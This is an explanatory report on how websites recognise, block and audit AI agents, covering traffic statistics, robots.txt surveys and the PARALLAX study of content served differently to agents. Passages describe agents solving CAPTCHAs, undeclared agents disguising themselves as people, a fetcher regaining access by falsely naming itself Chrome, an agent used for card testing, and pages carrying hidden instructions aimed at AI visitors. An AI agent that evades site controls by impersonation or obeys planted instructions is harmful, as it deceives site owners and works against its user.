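# How websites will adapt when most visitors are AI agents acting for users

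## How a website recognises its visitors and earns from them

AI agents can now use the web for a person. If someone asks for a cheap hotel in Lisbon, an agent can read pages, compare prices and, with permission, fill in the booking form. In response, site owners detect agents, admit some, block others, charge for access, and sometimes write pages meant to sway an agent's choice. Agents that act for a person are still a small share of web visitors in late 2026, but site owners and AI companies are already settling the terms on which these agents may browse.

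*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes the visitor the web was designed for as a single person who moves at human speed, reads for personal use and is socially and legally accountable for what they do. Protocols didn't need to specify these properties because nearly every visitor had them. Sites rely on them both to recognise visitors and to fund free pages.

### What one request reveals

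When a person opens a hotel's page in a browser, the browser contacts the site's server from a network address (an IP address), which the server needs in order to reply. Address ranges have registered owners, so the server can look up whether the request came from a home broadband provider, a mobile network or a data centre.

Browser and server then agree on how to encrypt the connection. The browser sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and different programs send different lists. Bocharov and Martinetti, in *Advancing Threat Intelligence*, call this kind of trait an efficient and accurate way to tell a browser from a Python script, meaning a short program that downloads pages. (They write for Cloudflare, which sells such detection.)

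When a browser requests a page, it also sends a line of text, the User-Agent string, that gives its name. Anyone can write anything in this string, and even an accurate one can be hard to read. OpenAI's example string for its search crawler starts like Chrome's on a Mac and gives the crawler's real name, OAI-SearchBot, only near the end.

The server sends back the page's text along with scripts, which are small programs for the browser to run. A simple downloader usually doesn't run them, but a real browser does. The scripts can then report the screen size, time zone, installed fonts and number of processor cores, and record the timing of each action as the visitor scrolls, types and clicks.

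A site can judge a visitor by four signals: the declared name, the network address, the technical fingerprint (connection settings, whether scripts run, and what they report) and behaviour over time. A false name is easy to give, while disguising an address is harder, though operators can rotate addresses to hide. Convincingly faking the other two requires something close to a real browser for the fingerprint and an imitation of how a person uses the site for the behaviour.

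A website can identify visitors more reliably by combining signals. For example, OpenAI publishes the addresses its named programs send requests from, so a server can use the address of a visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User to check whether it belongs to OpenAI. Some vendors also sign their requests cryptographically. A verified agent has passed a check like these, a declared agent gives a name that may be unchecked, and an undeclared agent presents itself as an ordinary browser.

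Many site owners leave all this work to an intermediary, a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai whose servers filter traffic between visitors and many sites. According to Cloudflare's *Bot detection engines*, a machine-learning model uses each request's headers, session traits and browser signals to score how likely the client is to be human, from 1 to 99. An intermediary can also compare traffic across many sites, which no single site can do. According to Cloudflare's *Signals Intelligence*, customers can see what share of a connection fingerprint's traffic comes from browsers, what share comes from known bots, and how many Cloudflare sites the fingerprint appears on. More than 20% of web domains sit behind Cloudflare, by the company's own count in Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*, so a change in its default settings can alter which visitors a large part of the web lets in.

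### robots.txt and the CAPTCHA

Automated visitors were a burden long before AI agents. According to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the webmaster Martijn Koster devised robots.txt because crawlers, programs that follow links and download pages, overwhelmed his site in 1994. Search engines adopted it, and it served as an informal standard for over twenty years. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, made it a proposed standard in *RFC 9309*, written by Koster, Illyes and colleagues.

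A robots.txt file is plain text at a fixed place on a site. Its rules come in groups, and each group opens with the name of a crawler:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
Allow: /checkout/help
```

GPTBot, which gathers training data for OpenAI, matches the group with its name and should stay away from the whole site. The asterisk group covers every other crawler and allows access to everything except the checkout pages. Those crawlers may still read the checkout help page, because the rule with the longest matching path takes precedence. If a file has no group for a crawler and no asterisk group, none of its rules apply to that crawler.

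Robots.txt works only if the crawler's operator cooperates, because the operator picks the crawler's name, reads the file and applies the rules. The rules "are not a form of access authorization", as Koster and colleagues put it, and listing a private page in the file makes its address public. OpenAI advises advertisers whose pages its crawlers cannot reach to check robots.txt first, and then the filters of a company like Cloudflare or Akamai. Its crawlers obey a disallow rule voluntarily, but the filters can block them whether or not they cooperate.

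The robots.txt standard deals with crawlers, and its example is a search engine that follows links. AI companies disagree about whether a program counts as a crawler if it fetches one page to answer one person's question. In December 2025 OpenAI removed its statement that ChatGPT-User complies with robots.txt, and it now writes that the rules "may not apply" because a user initiates the visit. In February 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, committed all its bots to following the file, including the one that fetches pages for users, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026). The same rule can therefore keep out one company's program but not another's. Only about 13% of some 668,500 sites had robots.txt entries for AI crawlers in September 2026, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*.

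Unlike robots.txt, which is only a request, a CAPTCHA is a test that visitors must pass. It is a puzzle, such as distorted letters or a grid of photographs, that people can solve easily and programs, at least originally, could not. Bandara and colleagues describe it as treating human biological capability as the access credential. The test is now much less useful because AI systems operating a browser can reason their way through such puzzles, as Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) note in *FP-Agent*. A correct answer no longer shows that a person is present, and a website that rejects visitors for wrong answers may shut out software sent by a paying customer.

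### Four kinds of AI visitor

Wang and colleagues sort the AI programs that visit websites into four kinds. The table gives them under plainer names.

| Kind | What it does | Examples | Is a person waiting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | Collects pages to train AI models | GPTBot, ClaudeBot | No |
| Search crawler | Indexes pages for later search results or AI answers | OAI-SearchBot, Claude-SearchBot | No |
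| On-demand fetcher | Retrieves a page when a user's question calls for it | ChatGPT-User, Perplexity-User | Yes |
| Browsing agent | Operates a real browser to carry out a user's task | ChatGPT Agent, Manus, Claude for Chrome | Usually |

The word "agent" covers both on-demand fetchers and browsing agents, which both act for a particular person. Cloudflare also groups them together. Lee and Becker define its "Agent" category as automated behaviour that acts for a person, usually in real time, to get something done. An owner who blocks this category to keep out chatbots that summarise articles therefore also keeps out browsing agents that come to buy something.

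In practice the categories overlap. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training, so an owner who refuses training risks disappearing from search results. Cloudflare planned to block these crawlers from September 2026 on sites whose owners had blocked training. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that it dropped the plan and added a setting that lets the three crawlers in but writes a no-training preference into robots.txt. Microsoft aims to support the preference from early 2027. A server can log that Bingbot fetched a page, but the request doesn't show what Microsoft will do with it, so the owner has to rely on what Microsoft says.

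### One hotel search, done four ways

When the person looking for a Lisbon hotel searches by hand, the requests come from a home or mobile IP address, with an ordinary browser name and the fingerprint of an ordinary laptop or phone. Scripts run and advertisements load. The person types slowly and irregularly, often pressing one key before releasing the previous one.

Suppose the same person asks ChatGPT the question, and ChatGPT sends its on-demand fetcher. The server gets a request for one page, with ChatGPT-User in the User-Agent string, from an IP address on OpenAI's list. The site can't observe any scrolling or typing. The fetcher usually doesn't run scripts, so it may miss prices that the hotel's site loads that way. The hotel never receives the person's own IP address, so it can tell from its logs that someone asked, but not who or where they were.

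A cloud browsing agent opens the page in a real browser on its vendor's computers, so scripts run and prices appear, but the fingerprint is that of the vendor's machine. In tests by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri. It pasted text into forms with the Windows and Linux shortcut Ctrl+V even when it claimed to run on a Mac. Manus, another cloud agent, reported no installed fonts. These quirks were found in particular versions on a purpose-built test site, and a vendor could remove them. The machine's location can also affect the customer, because a site that sets currency or offers by network address will use the data centre's country instead of the customer's.

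The last possibility is an agent inside the user's own browser, such as Claude for Chrome. Its requests come from the user's home IP address with the usual browser name, and the fingerprint largely reflects the user's own machine. The user may already be logged in to the hotel's loyalty scheme. Wang and colleagues conclude that IP address and User-Agent string cannot separate such agents from people, so a site has to rely on behaviour. In their tests, every browsing agent scrolled in jumps, and Claude by default filled in text fields without pressing a key. Agents in the user's browser have the most power to act for the user, because they can use the user's accounts and cookies, but they are also the hardest for a site to detect.

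### Free pages in return for attention

Recognition matters to site owners partly because of fraud and server costs, but much of the present conflict is about income. A travel magazine that reviews Lisbon hotels may charge its readers nothing and instead earn money from advertisers, who pay when people see or click the advertisements beside the reviews. Cloudflare explains that owners who rely on advertising let crawlers in for decades because Googlebot, Google's crawler, made their pages easier to find, which brought more readers and revenue. Lee and Becker call it a deal that held for 30 years, in which the crawler takes a copy and the site gets referrals.

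When an agent reads a page for a user, the user doesn't visit the site. If a fetcher reads the magazine's review and ChatGPT answers "the second one is quiet and costs 80 euros", the magazine has paid for the reporting and the server, but no one has looked at an advertisement, signed up for the newsletter or gone on to another article. A browsing agent may be slightly worse because it runs the page's scripts, so an advertisement can load and count as a view, and the advertiser then pays for it although no person saw it.

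According to Cloudflare data reported by PPC Land, AI companies crawl between 118 and nearly 50,000 pages for every reader they send back to a website. These ratios overstate what a website loses each time an agent reads a page for a user, because they include pages crawled to train models, when there is no waiting user to send to the site.

How much an owner loses depends on what the site sells. A hotel that takes a booking through an agent still fills the room, but the magazine has only its readers' attention to sell. Cloudflare's product treats the two kinds of site differently, following Lee and Becker's reasoning that an advertisement signals a page meant for a person to see. According to Blaze Commerce's *What changed in Cloudflare on September 15, 2026*, a new site that lives on advertising now blocks agents by default on pages that carry advertisements, while a new site without advertisements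 admits them by default. Blaze Commerce sells services to online shops and is a weak source for this, but these defaults follow from the reasoning Cloudflare published in July.

### Who wants what, and whom the agent answers to

The hotel search involves four parties. The user wants a good room at a low price, with little effort and without sharing more personal data than the booking needs. The agent vendor, the company that makes or runs the agent, wants it to work on every site, because an agent that many sites block is hard to sell. Vendors can also have other income to consider. ChatGPT carries advertising, and OpenAI runs a separate bot that checks advertisers' pages and may use their content to decide when to show an ad. The site owner wants revenue, protection from abuse and some control over who copies the content. The intermediary earns money from site owners and gains influence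 as more vendors need its approval to reach those sites.

Bandara and colleagues argue that an agent acting for a person should have the same right of access as that person, and that sites should limit the agent's speed instead of blocking it. This assumes that a site can tell there is a person behind the request. Usually the site can at best identify the vendor, whose good reputation guarantees little about its customers. Cloudflare's answer is to give access to agents that are open about who they are. Lee and Becker concede that such a system may fail people who cannot risk being identifiable, and that small sources of traffic need privacy.

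The user's position is the easiest to overlook, because the user is not on the page when the other parties settle terms. An agent is accountable to the user when the user can see what it was shown and what it did, can correct or replace it, and can trust that it serves no one else. In the Lisbon hotel example, the user must be able to check the page and price the agent relied on. If the agent ignored a request for a hotel with a lift, the user must be able to correct it, or switch to a competitor's agent and still have access to the same sites. No hotel, advertiser or vendor may have paid for a place at the top of the agent's list without the user's knowledge.

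A site owner can affect all of this without dealing with the user. If a hotel shows agents and people different prices, a user who checks by hand will see a different page from the one the agent saw. If it admits only the agents of two large companies, the user can switch only between those two.

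## Traffic counts: how many visitors are agents

Estimates of how much web traffic comes from machines range from more than half to less than 0.1%. The high figures include every program that requests a page, many of which are crawlers. Counts of browsing agents alone put them at well under 1% of visitors in November 2026.

### Cloudflare's 57.5%

The most quoted figure comes from Cloudflare's public dashboard, Cloudflare Radar, which showed that bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*). This count treats any automated client as a bot, including Googlebot, price scrapers and ChatGPT-User. On 3 June, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had passed people "for the first time in the Internet's history" and attributed this to agentic traffic (Hello Partner, 2026, *Bots have now surpassed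 human traffic online says Cloudflare CEO*).

Cloudflare's own data cast doubt on both claims. Over 2025, people made only 43.5% of page requests and non-AI bots made 47.9%, according to PPC Land. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) attributed another 4.5% to Googlebot and 4.2% to other AI bots. Bots therefore made 56.6% of requests, about one point below the level that Prince called a first. The human share rose during the year but was still 47% on 2 December, according to Search Engine Journal. According to Thales, a security company that publishes its own count, bots overtook people in 2023.

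*Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) also labels the rise of bots past 50% "agent traffic". Yet in its breakdown of Cloudflare's crawler requests, 52% are for AI training and over 36% come from mixed-use crawlers, which combine training, search and agent use. Most of the remaining requests, less than 12%, are probably for search, since PPC Land (2026) puts search crawlers at 10.7% in early June. (PPC Land presents this as a share of all page traffic, but its figures for training and search would then add up to more than its total for all bots.) Rynne Whitnah, who works on AI at IBM, says in IBM's *The web's top user?* that bots such as scrapers and search indexers have outnumbered people for quite a long time.

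### Counts that separate agents from other bots

HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) sorts AI traffic by purpose, based on more than a quadrillion interactions on customers' sites. Monthly AI-driven traffic nearly tripled between January and December 2025. In December, 74% of it came from training crawlers, 24% from "scrapers" that fetch current information for AI products, and 1.7% from browsing agents.

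The 1.7% is a share of AI traffic only, but it is easy to mistake for a share of all traffic. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026), HUMAN's chief executive, Stu Solomon, gives "about 2%" as the agentic share of the online traffic his company observed. If AI bots make about 4% of page requests, as they did on Cloudflare in 2025, 1.7% of their traffic is less than 0.1% of all page requests.

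HUMAN's scraper category also seems to contain most of the on-demand fetchers. ChatGPT-User alone accounted for 31.8% of AI-driven traffic over the year, almost the same share as the whole scraper category. So in HUMAN's data, on-demand fetchers generated far more traffic than browsing agents.

*Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) gives the most direct count of browsing agents. Packer's firm, Quantable, runs a detection service called Telltale Bot, which recorded 9.8 million visitors in the 30 days to 28 November. Browsing agents, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, made up 0.2% of them, and other bots made up 44%. Excluding those other bots, agents were 0.35% of visitors, or about 1 in 300. The low figure is more believable because Packer sells agent detection and would benefit from a higher one. But the service is two months old and has only a few dozen customers.

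Agents made up an even lower share of visits to large shops. According to *What AI Agents Did on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026* (2026), by Microsoft Clarity, a free tool that shows site owners how visitors use their pages, 979 shops received 497,870 agent sessions and about 546.4 million human ones on 28 November, the busiest day of the sales. Agents therefore accounted for 0.09% of sessions. This percentage may not be typical, because Microsoft picked the shops with the most agent traffic, which probably favours very big ones. The shops averaged more than half a million human sessions each that day.

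Neither Packer's count nor Clarity's is designed to capture on-demand fetchers. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 sites, gives some idea of how common they are. Bots account for 35% of visits to those sites, and on-demand fetchers account for 3.8% of that bot traffic, or about 1.3% of all visits. Browsing agents are not among the index's fifteen most active types of bot, the smallest of which accounts for 0.2% of bot traffic.

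### How one hotel search changes each share

Most of the gap between 57.5% and 0.2% comes from including or excluding crawlers, but the kind of request counted also affects the figures. Cloudflare's headline figure covers only requests for HTML, the text of a page. A browser that opens the page also requests images, scripts and style files, which many crawlers skip. Across all requests, bots' share on Cloudflare was 35.49% in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026).

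Telltale Bot, in contrast, counts visitors, and only those whose software runs scripts. Packer checked his 44% against Cloudflare's figure for the bots' share of JSON, a data format that a page's scripts often request. That figure was 39%, much closer to his own.

Suppose 100 people want a hotel in Lisbon. Ninety-nine search by hand, and each opens two pages on each of two hotel sites. The hundredth asks an agent, which opens one page at each of twenty hotels. (Sandi Besen, a research engineer at IBM, also uses the number 20 for the searches a research agent may run when someone looks something up.) Crawlers meanwhile collect 584 pages from the same sites without running scripts, and every page that opens in a real browser loads 30 further files. The shares then depend on the measure and on the kind of agent:

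| Measure | With an on-demand fetcher | With a browsing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent users as a share of the 100 people | 1% | 1% |
| Agent's share of page requests | 2% | 2% |
| Agent and crawlers' share of page requests | 60% | 60% |
| Agent and crawlers' share of requests of every kind | 5% | 9% |
| Agent's share of visits that a script on the page records | 0% | 9% |

The bottom row differs so much because the fetcher never runs the script that counts visitors, while the browsing agent runs it and is counted as a new visitor at all twenty hotels.

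By the same arithmetic, agents could be the majority of a hotel's visitors, crawlers aside, while nine people in ten still browsed for themselves. If 10 of the 100 people used browsing agents, the agents would make 200 visits and the other 90 people would make 180. The result depends on the task, because an agent that reorders dog food from one shop may open fewer pages than its user would have.

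The numbers also depend on which sites are counted. Packer points out that owners tend to sign up for Cloudflare or Telltale Bot because they already have trouble with bots, so both probably overstate how common bots are. More than 95% of the AI traffic that HUMAN Security saw went to retail, media and travel, so a hotel may see far more of it than a town council. Counting traffic can also add to it. In Known Agents' index, a bot named Known Agent, apparently the company's own, makes 5.5% of the bot traffic, more than ChatGPT-User does.

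### What agents do on a site

The largest published study of agents' behaviour also comes from Clarity. It covers 5.2 million sessions involving agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 230,511 projects (a project is roughly one website) between 13 August and 9 September 2026. *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 25.21% of the agent sessions included a checkout step, compared with 14.65% of human sessions on the same sites. About 20% of agent sessions included a form submission. Packer finds this unsurprising because agents are sent to do a task, while many human visitors are just browsing.

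Despite the large total, agents were rare on any one site. Packer divides the 5.2 million sessions by the number of projects and gets 23 per project over four weeks, or less than one a day.

The checkout figure has limitations. Rijo calculates that the percentages rest on about 1.2 million sessions, not the full 5.2 million. Clarity infers many of the steps from button text and interaction patterns, which can produce false positives. The figure also counts sessions that reached checkout, not purchases, which Clarity detected in only 0.2% of agent sessions at the 979 shops in November.

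HUMAN Security found that 2.3% of agent traffic in 2025 was on checkout pages and 77% was on product and search pages. The 2.3% can't be compared directly with Clarity's 25%, because HUMAN counts page views and Clarity counts sessions. If an agent views ten product pages and then the checkout page, HUMAN counts one page view in eleven as checkout, while Clarity counts the whole session as one with a checkout.

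Clarity also can't separate an agent's actions from its user's. Many agents stop at a login or payment page and hand control back to the person, but Clarity records the whole visit as one agent session. If a user later disputes an order, the site can't tell from that record whether the user or the agent placed it.

### Who counts, and what they miss

Most of the companies publishing these counts sell products that become more attractive as agent traffic rises. Cloudflare sells bot filtering and tools for publishers who want to charge AI companies. HUMAN sells protection against bots and fraud, and Quantable and Known Agents sell detection or analytics. Clarity is free, but Microsoft announced a new dashboard for agent activity in the same post as the 5.2-million-session study, and it also makes an agent, Copilot. These interests can influence which numbers a company emphasizes, even if the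 counts are accurate. HUMAN lists the 7,851% growth in agent traffic over a year among its key findings but gives the 1.7% share several pages later.

Undeclared agents are a more serious problem. Osmonbekov notes that detection systems can only measure traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known signature, and that agentic browsers that behave like people routinely get past them and may be counted as people. Microsoft does not explain how Clarity recognises agents, so outsiders can't estimate how many it misses.

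Still, only a very large undercount would change the overall picture. If Telltale Bot missed nine agents in ten, the true share of agents in Packer's sample would be 2%. For agents to be half of all visitors, it would have to miss about 250 for each one it finds, and almost nine in ten of the visitors it classifies as human would have to be software.

Counts based on the User-Agent string can also be too high, because they include impostors. HUMAN Security found that a significant portion of requests labeled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots came from outside those companies' infrastructure.

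Traffic counts also don't show what the user wanted, so someone testing payment cards can look like a keen shopper. HUMAN's researchers observed someone using an AI browser agent to find out which cards would work. Over two sessions, the agent tried 11 times to add a card and 6 times to pay, then turned to redeeming loyalty points.

### How far agents are from a majority

Machines were already the majority of visitors in 2025, if any automated client counts as a visitor and each page request as a visit. Browsing agents make up only 1 visitor in 500, so they would have to grow about 500-fold relative to everyone else to reach half. Including on-demand fetchers might raise the agent share to between 1% and 2% of visits, if the sites in Known Agents' index are typical.

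Some published growth rates make a 500-fold rise seem close. Naghdy (2026), in *Agents act, LLMs recommend, People browse*, reports for Microsoft that weekly agent sessions rose 88% in three weeks, to almost 2 million. If browsing agents kept growing at that pace from Packer's 0.2%, and other traffic stayed level, they would match all other visitors in about 30 weeks, around late June 2027.

Other growth rates give very different dates. At HUMAN's rate of 7,851% a year, the same rise would take about 17 months. At the 979 shops, agent sessions in Thanksgiving week were 23% above the average of the preceding days, and human sessions were 16% above it. If agents kept gaining on people at that rate, the rise would take about two years. OpenAI's agents had no more sessions on Cyber Monday than on 20 November, and at that rate the rise would never happen.

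None of these rates is a safe basis for a forecast. HUMAN's figure starts from a very low base, and total AI traffic in its data ended 2025 about a fifth below its October peak. Rijo points out that Microsoft did not specify which three weeks it compared, or whether more sites were receiving agents by the end. A single product can also change the total. Meta's Muse, which the summer study did not cover, accounted for 59% of the agent sessions at the 979 shops in November, and over the Black Friday weekend Meta was paying Muse users $25 after their first $100 purchase. Traffic also varies with the time of year. ChatGPT-User's requests peaked in 2025 at 16 times their January level, but Belson saw them dip between June and August, when many students were away.

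Packer compares such projections to that of a father who extrapolates from his baby's first months of growth and concludes that the child will be 17 feet tall at age three. The counts do support the weaker claim that people are using agents more, but a site owner can't use them to predict whether agents will be 1% or 30% of visitors at the end of 2027.

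## Web audits: what sites serve to declared agents

Traffic counts measure how many agents reach a site but not what the site serves them, so researchers audit websites. They read the rules that owners publish, or they request pages under an agent's name and record the reply. The most thorough audit so far, from October 2026, found that about one in five popular sites refuses a visitor that calls itself ChatGPT-User but can't prove it. Few of those sites announce the refusal in robots.txt.

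### What owners ask for in robots.txt

Robots.txt files are public and easy to survey, but the results depend heavily on which sites a survey covers. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the files of 569 startups that sell software or financial services to businesses. They found that 82% named no AI crawler, and only five sites excluded an on-demand fetcher. A startup's website is mostly marketing and documentation, which its owner wants AI systems to read. (The researchers run a company that measures how visible brands are in AI answers.)

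*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared about 3,300 reputable news sites with 672 that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check considers unreliable. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60% of the reputable ones used it to disallow at least one AI program from the entire site, compared with 9.1% of the unreliable ones. The share among reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023.

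An agent that obeys these files therefore loses access to much of the reliable press but almost none of the misinformation. Outright refusals differed less between the two groups. When the researchers requested home pages under the name ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the sites in each group refused. Under an older Anthropic name, 18% of reputable sites and 10% of the others refused. So the imbalance mostly affects users whose agents obey the files.

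Exclusion rates across the web as a whole are much closer to the startups' than to the newspapers'. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 10.6% of the top million sites excluded GPTBot in August and September 2025, 6.5% excluded ChatGPT-User and 4.0% excluded Googlebot.

Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools and benefits if the web looks hard to reach, reports a much higher figure. Its *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* adds the 12.7% of popular sites that name an AI crawler in a disallow rule to another 27.2% that supposedly exclude all automated visitors through the asterisk group. The 27.2% is hard to believe, because the data explorer for the same survey, Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), lists a blanket rule against the whole site on just 1.4% of sites. A blanket rule would also usually exclude Googlebot,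 which few owners want to do. Perhaps Zyte counted files that close only a few paths, such as an admin page.

The 12.7% is more useful, though it is older than it looks. Zyte published it in September 2026, but Zyte visited the sites in October 2025. The full report, Zyte's *The State of Web Access*, also breaks the count down by crawler, which allows a comparison with the other surveys:

| Sites surveyed | Date | Exclude an on-demand fetcher | Exclude a training crawler |
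|---|---|---|---|
| Startups (Mehri and colleagues) | October 2026 | 0.9% (any of four) | 3.2% (any of seven) |
| Popular home pages (Zyte) | October 2025 | 4.3% (ChatGPT-User) | 8.4% (GPTBot) |
| Top million sites (*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*) | August/September 2025 | 6.5% (ChatGPT-User) | 10.6% (GPTBot) |
| Reputable news (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | May 2025 | 45% (ChatGPT-User) | 53% (GPTBot) |

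In all four surveys, owners exclude training crawlers more often than on-demand fetchers. Outside the news business, few owners exclude either.

### How PARALLAX compares an agent's page with a person's

To learn how a server treats agents, an auditor has to request a page as an agent and compare the reply with what a person would get, which is harder than it sounds.

Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, describes how the choice of tool can mislead an audit. He requested pages from Time magazine with curl, a command-line tool, using the names GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, and concluded that Time refused both agents. But when he sent the same names from a Python program, Time served both. By elimination, he attributed the refusals to curl's connection fingerprint, which the site's filter apparently blocked when curl claimed to be a bot.

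Pages also change by themselves. A hotel's home page may show a different guest review each time it loads, so two copies can differ even if the site treats all visitors alike.

Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, built a measurement system, PARALLAX, to deal with both problems. In its main test, every request comes from the same program at the same network address, with Chrome's connection fingerprint. The program requests each page under 16 identities:

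- Chrome, as the reference for what a person would get;
- three on-demand fetchers (ChatGPT-User, Claude-User and Perplexity-User);
- two AI search crawlers and three training crawlers;
- Googlebot and Bingbot;
- four controls, including Firefox and an unknown "researchbot" that names no company;
- a Chrome client that asks for the page in Markdown, a plain-text format that is easy for AI systems to read.

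The identities differ only in the User-Agent string, except for the Markdown client, which also requests a different format. If the server treats two of the others differently, the User-Agent string is the likely cause.

PARALLAX requests each page 18 times within a minute or two. The first and last requests identify as Chrome. In between, it uses each of the other 15 identities in random order and Chrome once more at a random point. Comparing the first and last Chrome copies shows how much the page changes by itself.

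To compare two copies, the system breaks each text into overlapping five-word sequences. The difference δ is the share of all the sequences that the two copies don't have in common, from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with nothing in common. With C₁ and C₂ as the first and last Chrome copies and A as the agent's copy, the score is:

```
Δ = min( δ(C₁, A), δ(C₂, A) ) − δ(C₁, C₂)
```

Suppose a hotel page rotates its reviews, so the two Chrome copies differ by 0.10. If the agent's copy differs from the nearer one by 0.12, Δ is 0.02, which is below the threshold of 0.05, and PARALLAX treats this as ordinary variation. If the agent's copy differs by 0.60, Δ is 0.50, and PARALLAX flags the page. One added sentence barely changes Δ on a long page, so a second score counts words that appear only in the agent's copy.

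A site has no reason to treat the third Chrome copy differently from the other two, so any flag on it is a false alarm. Chen and colleagues set the thresholds on half of the sites to keep false alarms to at most 1% of them, then measured a rate of 0.9% on the other half. When they instead flagged any difference in the text, they flagged Chrome on 7.2% of sites, almost as often as the AI identities (7.7% to 8.9%). Auditors using that method would mistake rotating reviews for discrimination.

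To test whether PARALLAX detects real changes, the researchers made 1,480 test pages from 40 articles and deleted, replaced or added text in most of them for AI visitors only. PARALLAX found 97% of the planted changes and flagged none of the unmodified pages. It was weakest on the smallest deletions, catching 42% of them. The planted instructions to AI systems used the kinds of phrases that the detector looks for, so it may miss differently worded instructions on real sites.

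### Who gets refused

The main test covered 4,705 sites from a list of the 10,000 most popular domains. Many of the other domains serve no ordinary web page or duplicate another site. PARALLAX counted a refusal when an identity got an error, a block page or no answer within 25 seconds, but all three Chrome requests for the same page succeeded.

| Name given | Sites refusing, university network | Home connection | Data centre |
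|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Unknown bot | 5.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 16.0% | 11.9% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 16.3% | 12.1% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% | 21.0% | 16.4% |

The sites refused an unknown bot far less often than they refused ChatGPT-User. But they refused a fake Googlebot as often as ChatGPT-User, so most of these rules target well-known bot names, not AI in particular.

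The columns are not fully comparable. On the university network, PARALLAX tried up to three pages per site and counted the site as refusing if any page was refused. On the other two networks, it tried only the home pages of a smaller sample. In a statistical model that separates the factors, using the home connection lowered the chance of refusal by 3.3 percentage points. The low data-centre figures are odd, because site operators usually distrust data-centre addresses more. The figures may be low because the count excluded sites that refused even Chrome from the data centre.

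Less popular sites also refused on-demand fetchers less often. Among 2,047 sites ranked between 10,000 and one million, 7.8% to 10.9% refused them, while about 20% refused training crawlers.

All these measurements come from about one week in October 2026. Within that week, 98.6% of the refusals against AI identities recurred when Chen and colleagues tried again four or five days later. Cloudflare and Akamai serve 49% of the sites in the study but account for 75% of the refusals.

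Sites behind Akamai and Cloudflare refuse different visitors. Behind Akamai, 45% of sites refused ChatGPT-User and 32% refused the unknown bot, which suggests that they filter automated visitors in general. Behind Cloudflare, the figures were 27% and 0.9%, which suggests a rule that blocks AI agents by name. The intermediary's servers usually send the refusal, but an audit can't show whether the site's owner chose the rule or never changed a default.

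The share of sites that refused the on-demand fetchers also varied by type of site. It was lowest for software and documentation sites, at 11.5%, and reached 29% for online shops. Travel companies had one of the highest rates, at 37%, although that figure is based on only 83 sites.

### Refusals that robots.txt doesn't mention

Robots.txt would have predicted few of these refusals. Chen and colleagues found that 88% of them came from sites whose robots.txt had no rule against the fetcher. They also found that robots.txt excluded on-demand fetchers on 7% of sites, but 62% of those sites served the page anyway.

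Out of 100 popular sites, about 7 disallow fetchers in robots.txt, but 4 of those 7 serve them anyway. About 21 refuse ChatGPT-User, and 18 or 19 of those don't disallow it in robots.txt. Predicting a server's response from robots.txt would therefore be wrong for roughly 23 sites in 100.

This mismatch already existed in October 2024. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that 1,433 of the top 10,000 sites refused two Anthropic crawlers that month, and only 35 of them also restricted those crawlers in robots.txt. Owners may block crawlers for reasons that have little to do with a policy on AI. An executive quoted in Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* said that the drop in automated traffic can save almost as much as the blocking service costs.

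Many of the refusals also seem aimed at impostors, since PARALLAX claimed to be ChatGPT-User and Claude-User but sent requests from addresses that don't belong to OpenAI or Anthropic. To test a real agent, Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's own fetcher, which sends requests from the company's published addresses, to try to retrieve 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation.

Claude's fetcher received 77% of them. It declined another 14% because of robots.txt or another opt-out, and sites blocked only 2%. Most of these sites therefore served Claude's fetcher but not an unknown program using its name, which makes the one-in-five figure an upper limit on what Anthropic's users encounter. Chen and colleagues tested no other vendor's fetcher, and others may do better or worse. Claude's fetcher also runs different software from their test program, so its address may not fully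 explain the difference in results.

### What an honest name costs

An agent vendor without recognised addresses is in the same position as the PARALLAX test program, because a site can't distinguish its honest agent from an impostor. Chen and colleagues calculated how much access such an agent loses by identifying itself honestly. Among sites that refused an AI name but served a person's ordinary browser, 61% let the same program in when it called itself Chrome on the university network, and 69% did on the home connection.

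Suppose 100 sites that would serve a person refuse a small company's fetcher when it gives its real name. If the company changes that name to Chrome, 61 to 69 of the sites serve the fetcher. The rest still refuse it for other reasons, for example because it isn't a full browser.

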